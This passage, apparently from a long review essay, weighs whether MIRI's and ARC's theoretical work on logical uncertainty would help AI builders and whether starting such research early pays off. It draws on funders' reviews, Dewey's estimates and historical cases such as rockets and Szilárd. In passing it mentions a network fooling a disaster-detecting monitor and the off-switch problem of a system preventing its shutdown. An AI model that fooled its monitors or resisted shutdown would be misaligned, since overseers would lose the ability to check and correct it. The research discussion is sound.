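One proposed use of the estimates is to train a network so that its estimated chance of disaster becomes small. Wu and colleagues tried a harmless version by training a small network to imitate a random one, using their estimates in place of samples. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees apply only to random weights. The plan also requires a program that recognizes disasters. ARC acknowledges that a network smarter than this program might fool it.

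Another difficulty comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that a fast observer could learn nothing from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, analyzing the finished network would not help. Michael Winer of ARC, writing for himself in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, says the plan is to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. But nobody yet knows how best to describe such structure or use it in an estimate.

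Deduction also cannot reveal what inputs a network will receive in practice, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. Winer thinks researchers can safely learn this from samples, because the world, unlike the network, has not been through training that could have shaped it to fool people. ARC had spent very little time on the details. It had also hoped to detect when a network gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but nobody had managed to state this as a precise conjecture.

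David Matolcsi worked at ARC for a little more than a year, and *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes how he became skeptical of the whole plan. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections. Winer remains more hopeful, but he admits that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial example of finding and using structure in a trained network. He thinks good toy examples would help a great deal, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

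## Would a finished theory help the people who build AI systems?

ARC wants to give builders an estimate of the chance that a particular network will do something disastrous. MIRI had no such direct use in mind for a theory of logical uncertainty. Discussing *Inductive Coherence* in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) explained that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms and said he expected that advanced AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. So even a complete theory might not give builders anything they could run, and it would have to be useful in some other way.

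### What game trees did for computer chess

Soares and Fallenstein accept that nobody can explain why a system will succeed before it exists, but they think theorists can already work on stating the problem the system is meant to solve. They use chess as an example.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine that was touring the United States. He compared it with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. In a calculation, Poe argued, each step follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry it out. In chess no move follows necessarily from the position, and even if one player's moves did, the opponent's would not. He concluded that only a mind could play the game. (He was right about the Turk, which had a man hidden inside.)

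Claude Shannon supplied the missing idea in 1950. A tree starts from the current position and branches for every legal move, then for every reply, and so on until each game ends. Each ending scores 1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins, and every earlier position gets its value from the positions that can follow it. That value is the highest among them if it is White's turn and the lowest if it is Black's. Suppose White has two moves. After one of them, Black can choose between positions worth 1 and −1, so that move is worth −1. After the other, both of Black's choices are worth 0, so White should play it. The same rule gives every position in chess a value, and a machine can follow it.

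No computer can build the whole tree, since Shannon estimated the number of possible games at around 10^120. But the tree defines the value that a program is estimating when it looks a few moves ahead and then counts the pieces. Its programmer can therefore look for positions where counting pieces gives a bad estimate, such as when a queen is about to be captured, and make the program search further in them. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it would be hard to justify confidence in any chess shortcut without the idea of the full tree, and that builders of more general systems will have only their intuitions until somebody finds an equivalent idea for those systems.

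Soares described the whole problem of AI as one of logical uncertainty. Let f be a function that takes an agent's next action and returns a number for how good the universe would then be. The agent needs an action that makes f large, but it cannot compute f, just as a chess program cannot compute the value of most positions. A theory of logical uncertainty would explain how to estimate f, and a theory of decisions would explain which function f should be. Soares found it worrying that nobody knew how to define or estimate f correctly, even in principle.

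The analogy with chess is weakest on the point that matters most to builders, which is whether their systems approximate the method the theory describes. Traditional chess programs search part of Shannon's tree, so a programmer can compare a shortcut with the full search in simple endgames. But nobody designs a neural network as an approximation to a logical inductor. Soares argued that if a system's rules of thumb approximate something that would not work, the system probably won't work well either. That seems right, but the argument assumes that the system approximates some ideal method, and that describing this method would tell builders something about the system.

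### What the 2016 reviewers thought

Before deciding how much to give MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked for its best recent work and received five results. Open Philanthropy classed four of them as work on logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, the paper on the EvOp algorithm, an early draft of Kosoy's work on optimal estimators, and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. The fifth was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had built software for a proof-checking system to reason about a copy of itself. Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review the written papers. Its own technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, also reviewed them. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer, reviewed logical induction, after MIRI presented it to them in person.

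Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains most of the reviews of the published work. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was received most favorably. Its outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The paper's software lets a system trust a chain of successors of any chosen length, if one assumes that enough extremely large sets exist. But the paper did not apply this to any real program that updates itself. One internal reviewer thought that future systems would mostly rely on rules of thumb instead of proofs, so the problem would probably never arise.

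*Inductive Coherence* received less favorable reviews. One outside reviewer, who was working on decision-making with limited computation, liked the general subject but saw little use for the results. The reviewer did not see why anyone should care about sequences of sentences in which each implies the next, and pointed out that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential. If that means 2^(2^n) steps at stage n, stage 5 takes about 4 billion steps and stage 10 takes more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. The reviewer also suspected that no program could compute how far an estimate was from its final value, which would make the estimates hard to use. Another outside reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not.

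Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness, but the running time troubled him less. The standard ideal methods of induction cannot be computed at all, and they still don't explain how to make predictions about mathematical conjectures. He therefore saw a doubly exponential method as progress, mainly because it was computable.

An internal reviewer's objection was more directly about safety. The reviewer argued that a reasoner that misses many patterns could be safe if it is suitably unsure about them, while an inductively coherent reasoner could be dangerous because it may be certain today of something it has not proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct it. The reviewer preferred research on faults in existing systems and gave the example of Q-learning, a common method for learning the value of actions from experience. Q-learning tends to overestimate these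 values because it takes the highest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose that ten actions are all worth 0, and that each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The highest estimate is 1 unless all ten are too low, which happens once in 1,024 times. Double Q-learning reduces this problem by keeping two separate sets of estimates, using one to pick an action and the other to value it. In this example, the second estimate is right on average. Researchers had applied this method to modern systems and improved their performance.

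Soares agreed that this was valuable research, but he expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. He thought the real disagreement was about whether a dedicated effort could change the kind of AI people build, as the move from hand-written expert systems to deep learning had done, and whether safety required such a change.

The paper on EvOp fared worst. One reviewer found gaps in its proofs, which Jessica Taylor, one of its authors, then filled. Another thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. One suggestion was to use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that this method fails on the paper's coin example, but he conceded that neither this paper nor *Inductive Coherence* was especially compelling alone. He was more interested in the conflict between their methods, because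 trying to resolve it had led to logical induction.

Open Philanthropy likened the total output it had reviewed to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. It judged that the research agenda had little potential to reduce risks compared with other work it might fund, but called this conclusion particularly tentative. Its advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered.

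Before these reviews came in, Soares had predicted a 60 percent chance that an outside reviewer would find *Inductive Coherence* mediocre, and 20 percent each for good and bad. Open Philanthropy noted MIRI's view that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, their lack of enthusiasm is weak evidence. For example, if reviewers would be unimpressed by 80 percent of important work in a new field and 95 percent of unimportant work, a poor review lowers the odds that the work is important by only about a sixth. The specific objections are stronger evidence than the general impression. One objection, that we can infer little about a system that must act today from a guarantee about the distant future, also applies to logical induction, which none of the outside reviewers saw.

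### Dewey's estimate

In 2017, when Dewey was leading Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, he published an assessment of what MIRI calls highly reliable agent design, or HRAD. He had spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI considered this research important. HRAD includes logical uncertainty, decision theory, realistic world-models and reasoning about smarter successors. Dewey did not give a separate estimate for logical uncertainty.

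The best case for HRAD that Dewey could construct rests on general ignorance rather than any particular failure. Once some AI systems become capable enough, people will no longer be able to intervene. If builders lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason and decide, they will probably make many mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic. Dewey shared most of MIRI's complaints about AIXI and Solomonoff induction, and he agreed that people should be very worried about building systems this capable without a description that justifies confidence in them. But he doubted that HRAD would provide one.

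Dewey's main reason was the lack of a precedent. As he understood it, HRAD aims to find axioms that completely describe some aspect of reasoning and that people would choose because they are desirable in themselves. He had found no case in which anybody had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or to design a system without the problem. The obvious candidates, AIXI and Solomonoff induction, did not seem to have been of any practical use. Two accomplished machine learning researchers did tell him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he considered that a much weaker kind of benefit. He also suspected that calling a neural network an approximation to Solomonoff induction, because it predicts its next input, would not help anyone understand how the network works or how it might fail.

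Dewey was also struck by how few AI researchers supported HRAD. He considered that they might have misunderstood it, since MIRI works outside universities and writes in an unusual style. He thought something like this had happened to MIRI's work on decision theory, which he believed was good philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up. But a few philosophers who had studied that work seriously had vouched for it, while the technical advisers who had studied HRAD most closely were not persuaded. Dewey gave the advisers' opinion more weight than any other evidence on this point. AI researchers had also adopted some of MIRI's other topics, such as how to build systems that let people correct them, so poor communication could not be the whole explanation.

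Given these two considerations, Dewey thought there was about a 20 percent chance that mature HRAD work would significantly help researchers build aligned AI by the time anyone could build advanced AI, if they did relatively little other alignment research. Much of that 20 percent came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the systems of 2017.

He then considered other research. Drawing heavily on Christiano's ideas, he thought the most promising alternative was to train systems to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. Such a system could make a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It could also learn the rules of thumb and sanity checks that people use when they are unsure which theory of reasoning is correct, so nobody would need to settle that question first. The system would not have to imitate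 people perfectly. Christiano argued that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed.

When Dewey took this alternative into account, his credence that HRAD would be very helpful fell to about 10 percent, and he thought this figure should guide decisions. In other words, he expected other research to make HRAD unnecessary in about half of the cases where it would otherwise have helped. He thought it possible but unlikely that logical uncertainty would be needed to make learned reasoning reliable.

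One commenter objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticized it. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticize, and that MIRI would face many of the same difficulties, such as reliability problems in logical inductors similar to those in machine learning. That similarity is a serious problem for the idea that a finished theory would make learned systems unnecessary. A logical inductor also uses traders' past records to learn which ones to rely on, so its builders may not understand the strategies that determine its prices.

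Dewey still wanted someone to fund HRAD, because he thought a 10 percent chance of significant help was worth pursuing and other funders were likely to neglect it. He respected MIRI's researchers enough to think it would be wrong to give their views a very low credence, such as 1 percent. He favored enough support for researchers to keep testing whether HRAD applied to advanced AI and for others to discover the work, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size for this. Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI $3.75 million, citing an anonymous expert who thought highly of *Logical Induction*. The expert was one more advocate of the kind Dewey had found missing, but this favorable judgment of the research did not supply the practical example he had asked for.

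### Is probability theory the missing precedent?

In his reply to Dewey, Soares denied that MIRI studied logical uncertainty to prevent one particular failure it foresaw. He argued that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will face both logical and empirical uncertainty, so understanding how it handles them should help with many problems. He illustrated the risk with a decision by the designers of the programming language C in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. The choice seemed minor, but programs that misjudge where a text ends have caused security problems ever since.

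Soares also thought AIXI had limited influence because it combines ideas that AI researchers were already using, such as searching through trees and preferring simple hypotheses, so it adds little for someone who knows those ideas. He thought probability theory was a better precedent because Bayesian justifications had proved useful in machine learning. He expected a good formal account of logical uncertainty to be useful in similar ways.

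A spam filter shows what he might have in mind. Suppose two words are each four times as common in spam as in other mail, and they always appear together. A simple filter treats them as independent and multiplies the odds of spam by 4 twice. If the odds start even, they become 16 to 1, a probability of 94 percent. But the second word adds no information, so the correct odds are 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Probability theory explains why the filter is overconfident and how to correct it. The theory's axioms completely describe one aspect of reasoning, and people defend them as desirable in themselves, so by Dewey's own definition this looks like a case where a complete set of axioms helped someone fix an AI system.

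That answers the broadest form of Dewey's objection, but it does not show that a theory of logical uncertainty would help in the same way. Builders can already use probability theory to find the error in how the filter treats a single message. The theorems about logical inductors allow any finite number of bad prices, so they cannot show that a particular estimate is wrong. Some properties that logical inductors eventually have, such as calibration, would be useful to check, but builders could already take these from ordinary probability and statistics. To be as useful as Soares hoped, a finished theory would need new results about reasoners with a fixed amount of time, which logical induction did not provide.

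Another commenter suggested a different precedent, from software that runs several processes at once. Such programs can fail because two processes change the same data at the same time, or because each waits forever for the other. Engineers use temporal logic to state requirements such as "a process that asks for the printer eventually gets it", and then check whether a design meets them. Temporal logic doesn't describe the whole program, or how fast or pleasant it is to use. Dewey found the comparison interesting. It suggests that a theory can help builders without covering everything a system does, and that even a guarantee about what "eventually" happens can be useful. But a program can search a finite design for a sequence of steps in which the printer never becomes available. Logical induction came with no comparable way to find the claims a reasoner will keep getting wrong.

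Dewey proposed AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a test case. AlphaGo cannot search every possible game, so it has to estimate which player would win from each position, which makes it a working system that faces logical uncertainty. If HRAD could explain how such programs fail, it would have the kind of success Dewey was looking for, and he thought attempts like this were the most likely way for his estimate to rise. One of Open Philanthropy's internal reviewers had used the same example in 2016. If a player can move from one position to another that is winning for that player, the first position must be winning too, so AlphaGo's estimates should become more consistent as it searches further. The reviewer expected that studying a system like this would easily yield stronger results than those in *Inductive Coherence*.

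### Four claims about how theory could help

Some of the disagreement arises because people defend HRAD for different reasons. Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguish four claims in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* and point out that supporters have sometimes been unclear about which one they are making.

| Claim | What the research would do | Does it need a precise theory? |
|---|---|---|
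| Incidental usefulness | Teach people something relevant to AI safety | No |
| Removing confusion | Clarify ideas such as agency and logical uncertainty | No |
| Precise specification | Let people build at least one advanced, aligned system from the ground up | Yes |
| Prediction | Let people predict roughly what any agent will do, however it works inside | Yes |

People can believe that HRAD is incidentally useful without ranking it above other research. The other three claims are much stronger, because each includes the idea that aligning smarter-than-human AI is hopeless without this kind of progress.

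Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build on it for two or more levels. Their example is deriving economics from individual preferences. With a precise theory, people could derive trade and markets from those preferences, and then derive inflation and recessions from trade and markets. An imprecise theory may be useful at one level, but conclusions built on top of it become unreliable. For logical uncertainty, the levels might be a criterion for good reasoning, an algorithm that meets it, and the behavior of a large system that only roughly resembles the algorithm.

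Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted that a theory of this kind exists. In 2018 he called the view that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence "realism about rationality", and he asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and physicists can derive a great deal from that definition. Biologists can also define fitness, for example as an organism's expected number of offspring. But they can't tell from that definition whether thicker fur would make a fox fitter, because the answer depends on many details about foxes and where they live.

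Logical induction fits this comparison uncomfortably well. Its criterion is exact and has many proven consequences. But whether a reasoner makes good guesses next week depends on which traders it consults, and the criterion puts almost no limits on that choice. Christiano has likewise suggested that the details of good reasoning may be messy.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, expected that MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to support further levels. According to Rice and Manheim, he also argued that an imprecise theory would not be enough to help with alignment. If he is right on both points, the claims about specification, prediction and removing confusion all fail. Dewey objected instead that even if a precise theory existed, approximating it in a practical system might take too much computation or lose most of the properties that made it attractive.

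Not everyone at MIRI was relying on a precise theory. Demski thought that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, but he said he did not believe in a "true rationality out there in the world". He worked on these problems because he was still confused about them, and because safety work seemed fairly hopeless to him while people were so confused about what they were trying to make safe. Ngo's doubt does little to weaken this position, but he also replied that research on machine learning, and perhaps on human psychology, can remove confusion too.

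Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's cofounder, gave an example of what removing confusion might look like. People used to joke that it could be dangerous to stand next to the off switch of a powerful AI. Stuart Armstrong turned this into the precise problem of designing a system's goals so that it has no reason either to press the switch or to stop anyone from pressing it. His first solution failed, but later researchers knew what they had to solve. Logical uncertainty had a similar success in 2016, when researchers discovered that MIRI's two partial solutions conflicted and so learned what a full solution had to combine.

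Yudkowsky expected the ideas that end up in safe AI systems to be so simple that most reviewers would think they could have found them. That may be true, and it would explain some of the reaction in 2016. But the claim is hard to test, because reviewers would say the same about simple ideas that are useless. A case where a builder avoided a mistake because of the theory would be better evidence.

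Prediction is the most ambitious of the four claims. Rice and Manheim found critics who attributed it to MIRI but no MIRI researcher who had made it. But John Wentworth, an independent researcher, pursues it. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which explains how heat and gases behave. Physicists could in principle calculate that behavior from the laws governing each particle, but in practice they could predict little of interest that way. ARC is attempting something similar for particular neural networks, and its difficulties with a few hundred weights suggest how hard it would be to do this for every possible agent.

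A theory that helps builders could also help those who care little about safety. Wei Dai, whose ideas MIRI's work on decision theory builds on, has warned that HRAD research might speed up AI and leave less time to make it safe, and he gave this as a reason he had stopped working on decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that a good theory of logical uncertainty might make all kinds of intelligent systems easier to design, but thought it would make aligned systems in particular markedly easier to design. The chess analogy does not support this second claim, because although Shannon's trees helped programmers understand their programs, programmers mostly used them to make the programs win.

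## Does starting early make it likelier that the theory is ready in time?

A theory that would help the builders of advanced AI is no use to them if it arrives after they have made their main design decisions. So Soares and Fallenstein needed a second argument, about timing. They wanted researchers to start on logical uncertainty while smarter-than-human systems were "still firmly in the domain of futurism".

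Both versions of Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda give much the same reasons for starting early. Researchers could make progress on these problems immediately, whereas most of the work of aligning a real system has to wait until someone has a design for one. Few people were studying these problems. The agenda leaves out program verification, which it calls crucial, because a large community was already working on it. The theory also might not appear in the normal course of AI research. Engineers often get something to work before anyone can explain why, and Soares and Fallenstein thought that rules of thumb for reasoning under logical uncertainty might be enough to produce a superhuman system that nobody understood. They also worried that society would accept unsafe autonomous agents, contrary to a 1994 prediction by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that it would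 reject such agents unless someone had a credible way to make them safe.

The two versions differ more in how they answer the objection that the work might prove irrelevant. In the earlier one, in a section called "What If This Work is Irrelevant?", Soares and Fallenstein replied that all work done in advance runs this risk, and that the choice is between starting now and trying "to come up with all the relevant theory at the last minute". In the next section, they asked readers to imagine their chagrin at urgently needing a mature theory a few decades later and finding that the field had not advanced. They attributed waiting to a "cognitive bias surrounding the fear of wasted effort". In the later version, they dropped the chagrin and the bias, granted that the work might turn out to be irrelevant, and answered that "failing to make preparations at all poses substantially larger risks".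 They also hoped for "some promising inroads" rather than "promising progress", and added that it was unclear whether anyone could fully solve the problems.

Many skeptics would choose to wait ten or fifteen years and start once people know more about the systems they will build, but neither version considers this option. Starting at the last minute is bad, and never preparing is worse, but this does not show that 2015 was a better time to start than 2025.

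A simple formula separates the points in dispute:

gain from starting now = a × (q₁ − q₂).

Let a be the chance that a finished theory would help, q₁ the chance of having it in time if researchers start now, and q₂ the chance if they start later. Dewey's credence suggests 0.10 for a. Nobody has good estimates of the other two, but suppose that q₁ is 0.4 and q₂ is 0.2. The gain from starting now is then 0.10 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.02, or one chance in fifty that the theory helps because researchers started early. The other rows of the table also use invented numbers, to show how people could disagree.

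| View | a | q₁ | q₂ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Builders need the theory, and late work would fail | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| A finished theory would rarely help | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| The problem is too hard for either start | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| People who start later would catch up | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.002 |

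The last three views all imply the same small gain from starting early, but different evidence would change each one. For example, a case where a builder avoided a mistake because of the theory would answer the first view but not the other two.

A small gain can still be worth a lot of money. In a discussion of Sinick's *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013), which introduced a MIRI project on long-range planning, one commenter compared AI risk with asteroids. Astronomers had spent about $100 million on tracking asteroids, which by a generous estimate removed a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. At that rate, removing a one-in-100,000 risk would justify spending $1 billion. But this argument supports every kind of safety research that has some chance of working. It is harder to show that the few researchers working on the theory of logical uncertainty couldn't have done more good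 by working on something else, or on the same subject later.

### Work on a problem that is still far off

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined this question in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. His main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe may learn afterward that another risk was more serious, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that regulation would have been more effective, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Later researchers may also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

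Nearsightedness complicates the formula, because a may also depend on when the work starts. With the numbers above, an early start has a 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04 chance of producing a theory that is both ready and helpful. Suppose researchers who waited would know enough about real systems to aim better, giving their theory a 0.20 chance of helping. A late start would then also have a 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance, so starting early would gain nothing.

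Soares and Fallenstein tried to protect their agenda from this problem by choosing questions that almost any advanced system would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. This precaution is reasonable, and logical uncertainty meets the criterion better than most topics, since no computer will ever have time to work out everything. But the precaution does more to keep the question relevant than to make the answer useful. A theory about prices for sentences of arithmetic could solve the general problem and still be of little use to someone whose system does not work with sentences.

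Ord also listed kinds of work that are more valuable when done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction saves more effort than a late one. Lasting improvements in skills or organization bring benefits for longer. Growth can be even more valuable, since an hour of recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of work later. In a recent survey of AI experts, the median respondent gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the most prominent researchers gave even odds by 2050. With that much time, Ord recommended concentrating on direction, skills and growth for about a decade and leaving most research on specific risks until afterward.

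He allowed that some early research may be necessary to find out whether a risk is real, to earn academic respect, or to keep a movement together, and these exceptions fit MIRI's work rather well. One commenter added that doing interesting research attracts people who want to do it too, while only talking about research attracts people who like to talk. On this view, a paper about logical uncertainty could be worth writing in 2015 even if nobody ever used its theorems, provided that it brought good mathematicians into the field or helped them see which questions to drop. This is easier to achieve than a finished theory, but it is a different goal, and almost any interesting problem related to AI safety could serve it.

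### An early deadline

Nobody in 2015 knew when AI builders would need the theory. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that this uncertainty makes early research on specific problems more valuable than Ord's essay suggests. If advanced AI takes fifty years, thousands of people may work on its safety before it arrives, and one more researcher today will make little difference. If it takes fifteen, far fewer people will have worked on it, and those who would have joined the field later will be too late to help. If AI comes early, people working today therefore have an unusually large influence on what happens, which can make up for an early arrival being less likely.

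His calculation assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand. He suggested that each doubling of the total work then adds about the same amount to the chance of success. An extra person-year would therefore raise that chance about ten times as much when the total is 10 person-years as when it is 100.

Cotton-Barratt compared the value of work aimed at AI arriving within two decades with that of work aimed at AI arriving in the five decades after that. His first model multiplies three ratios, which he estimated by collecting guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median guesses were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that people could aim their work 1.5 times as well at the early case, and that the late case would eventually receive 10 times as much work. The product is 3.3, so under this model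 work on the early case is about three times as valuable.

The second model assumes that research attracts more research, so that adding 1 percent to all the work done so far also adds 1 percent to the total at every later date. This favors the more neglected problem. The median guess was that people had done a third as much work on the early case as on the late one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so in this model work on the late case is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early case. The guesses varied widely, and Cotton-Barratt did not take the results at face value. In the first model, combining all the lowest guesses gives 0.12, and combining all the highest gives 153.

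In the first model, the chance of having a theory of logical uncertainty by the deadline depends only on how much work people have done by then, regardless of order. If builders need the theory in 2050, a year of work in 2015 and an equally well-aimed year in 2035 add the same amount to that chance. A commenter on Ord's essay made a similar point, that someone who makes the easy discoveries early leaves only hard ones for everybody else. An early start therefore needs some other advantage, which it can have if the deadline comes early.

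Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the deadline comes early. Starting now gives a 0.3 chance of meeting an early deadline and a 0.5 chance of meeting a late one, while starting in fifteen years gives chances of 0 and 0.4. The early case then adds 0.2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.06 to the difference between q₁ and q₂, and the late case adds 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.08. So more than two-fifths of the benefit of starting now comes from the early case, even though that case has only a one-in-five chance of happening.

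An early deadline may also call for a different kind of research. Cotton-Barratt thought that people preparing for one might do well to guess what kind of AI was coming and solve the problem for that kind, instead of looking for a solution that covers every kind. MIRI's agenda was instead to develop a general theory of good reasoning. Such a project benefits from several decades of work, and it is among the least likely to be ready if only one or two decades are available.

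Cotton-Barratt did agree with a point that Soares and Fallenstein had removed from their agenda. Preparations for an event with a 1 percent chance will later look foolish 99 times out of 100. Few people want to spend twenty years that way, so he suspected that fear of embarrassment was keeping people from worthwhile work. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later analysis from the Center on Long-Term Risk, also concludes that funders should probably be spending more now. It covers safety work as a whole, so it doesn't settle how much of the money should go to mathematics.

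### Discoveries that have to come in order

The best argument for starting work on a general theory long before anyone needs it is that adding more people cannot speed up some research. Ord compares such research to building a skyscraper, where workers have to finish the frame of one story before starting the next.

Suppose a theory requires five discoveries, each takes four years, and nobody can begin one until the previous one is complete. The theory will take twenty years, even with unlimited money. A group that starts twenty-five years before the deadline will succeed, and a group that starts fifteen years before it will fail, so q₁ is 1 and q₂ is 0. If each discovery takes only one year, both groups succeed and the early start gains nothing. The argument therefore depends on how long the steps take.

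Ord was least certain about this consideration of all those in his essay. In the examples he knew from business, the delays were a couple of years at most, which would be a reason to start before the last moment but not decades ahead.

The history of logical uncertainty gives mixed evidence. The steps from Garrabrant's first work on the Benford test to logical induction seem to have had to come in order, since the conflict between the two partial solutions led to the full one. But a handful of people took all these steps between 2015 and September 2016. Almost fifty years separate Gaifman's theorem of 1964 from Demski's prior of 2012, but hardly anyone was trying to get from one to the other, so the gap is weak evidence of how fast a determined group could have gone.

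A skeptic can also point out that far more people will work on AI safety once advanced AI looks close. If a few researchers could finish the theory in several decades, a large part of the AI field might do it in a fraction of the time. The argument is convincing for work that people can divide among themselves, such as checking many special cases, but less so when nobody has yet thought of the right question, a difficulty that Poe's essay on the chess machine illustrates. Early AI systems could speed up the research too, though Soares and Fallenstein doubted that people could safely leave this part of it to machines.

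### Rockets, bombs and bacteria

Arguments of this kind barely constrain q₁ and q₂, so MIRI looked at historical cases. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, asked Jonah Sinick to develop the strongest case against MIRI's plans. The objection was that even if AI arrives later this century, nobody can know so far in advance what to do about it. Muehlhauser and Sinick listed people who had made predictions ten or more years ahead and acted on them.

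MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) reports the first findings and draws no confident conclusions. One case shows that a correct theory can come with bad advice. Svante Arrhenius worked out in the 1890s how carbon dioxide warms the Earth, and scientists still use his equation. But he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected the warming to do more good than harm, so anyone who had acted on his views would have burned more coal. A more encouraging story is about a policy institute that the Ford Foundation set up in India. It seemed to achieve nothing for ten years, but in the economic crisis of 1991, officials who had learned from it knew which reforms to make. Sinick could not find anyone to confirm this account.

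Muehlhauser and a colleague, Bill Hibbard, soon made a more positive case for early theory in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They objected that testing and formal verification "lack foresight", because engineers can apply them only to systems that already exist. They proposed using theoretical models as well, as people had done in physics, computing and space travel.

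The most famous example from space travel is the rocket equation, which the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in May 1903. As ESA's *Konstantin Tsiolkovsky* explains, he applied Newton's law to the gas that a rocket expels. If the gas leaves at speed u, and burning the fuel reduces the rocket's mass from m₀ to m₁, the rocket's speed increases by

u × ln(m₀/m₁),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, suppose a rocket has to gain 9 kilometers per second, which is roughly enough to reach orbit. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometers per second, m₀/m₁ has to be about 20, so 95 percent of the mass at launch must be fuel. With an exhaust speed of 4.5, the ratio falls to about 7.4 and the fuel to 86 percent. Calculations like these told Tsiolkovsky that spacecraft would need liquid fuel, as Mitchum (2023) recounts in *Tsiolkovsky Proposes Using Liquid Oxygen for Space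 Travel*. He was right, and the first satellite did not reach orbit until 1957.

The theory was thus ready half a century early and was exactly what engineers needed, but the early start made little difference. According to the magazine Shaastra, Tsiolkovsky worked in obscurity until the German scientist Hermann Oberth's ideas about rockets caused excitement in Russia two decades later. Tsiolkovsky then republished his old work to prove that he had been first. Historians credit Tsiolkovsky, Oberth and the American Robert Goddard with founding the theory of rockets. Without Tsiolkovsky's work, the equation would still have been available decades before anyone launched a satellite. In terms of the formula, a was close to 1, but q₁ and q₂ were nearly equal. The equation also follows in a few lines from laws that physicists had known for two centuries, whereas logical uncertainty had no such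 laws to start from.

Leó Szilárd, a physicist who had fled the Nazis, came closer to what MIRI was attempting. In 1934, four years before the discovery of nuclear fission, he patented the nuclear chain reaction and noted that it could cause explosions. The British War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936. AI Impacts, in *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), judged this a reasonably good match for AI safety work, because the danger was new, most other scientists took no interest for at least five years, and there would be little opportunity to learn from mistakes. Sinick was less impressed, because he thought it obvious that a huge release of energy could be destructive and that a Jewish refugee would want to keep the idea from the Nazis.

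Katja Grace studied Szilárd's efforts for MIRI in 2015. According to MIRI's summary, it isn't clear whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, and it did neither. His later campaign to stop physicists from publishing sensitive results was more successful, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie insisted on publishing a paper about the neutrons that fission releases. Several governments then began weapons programs. Szilárd probably slowed the German program somewhat, but it was so far behind for other reasons that this may not have mattered. In *Linkpost*, Langosco (2022) reviews a later case study of how Szilárd and other scientists failed to influence decisions about the bomb. Langosco accepts at least its weaker lesson, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions involved. A correct theory of logical uncertainty would also have trouble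 influencing decisions if the companies building AI had no reason to read it.

Grace's other study concerned a meeting in California in February 1975, at which biologists agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, compared it with AI safety work on six features that make such work look unpromising:

- The problem is unlike earlier ones.
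- Few leading scientists are worried about it.
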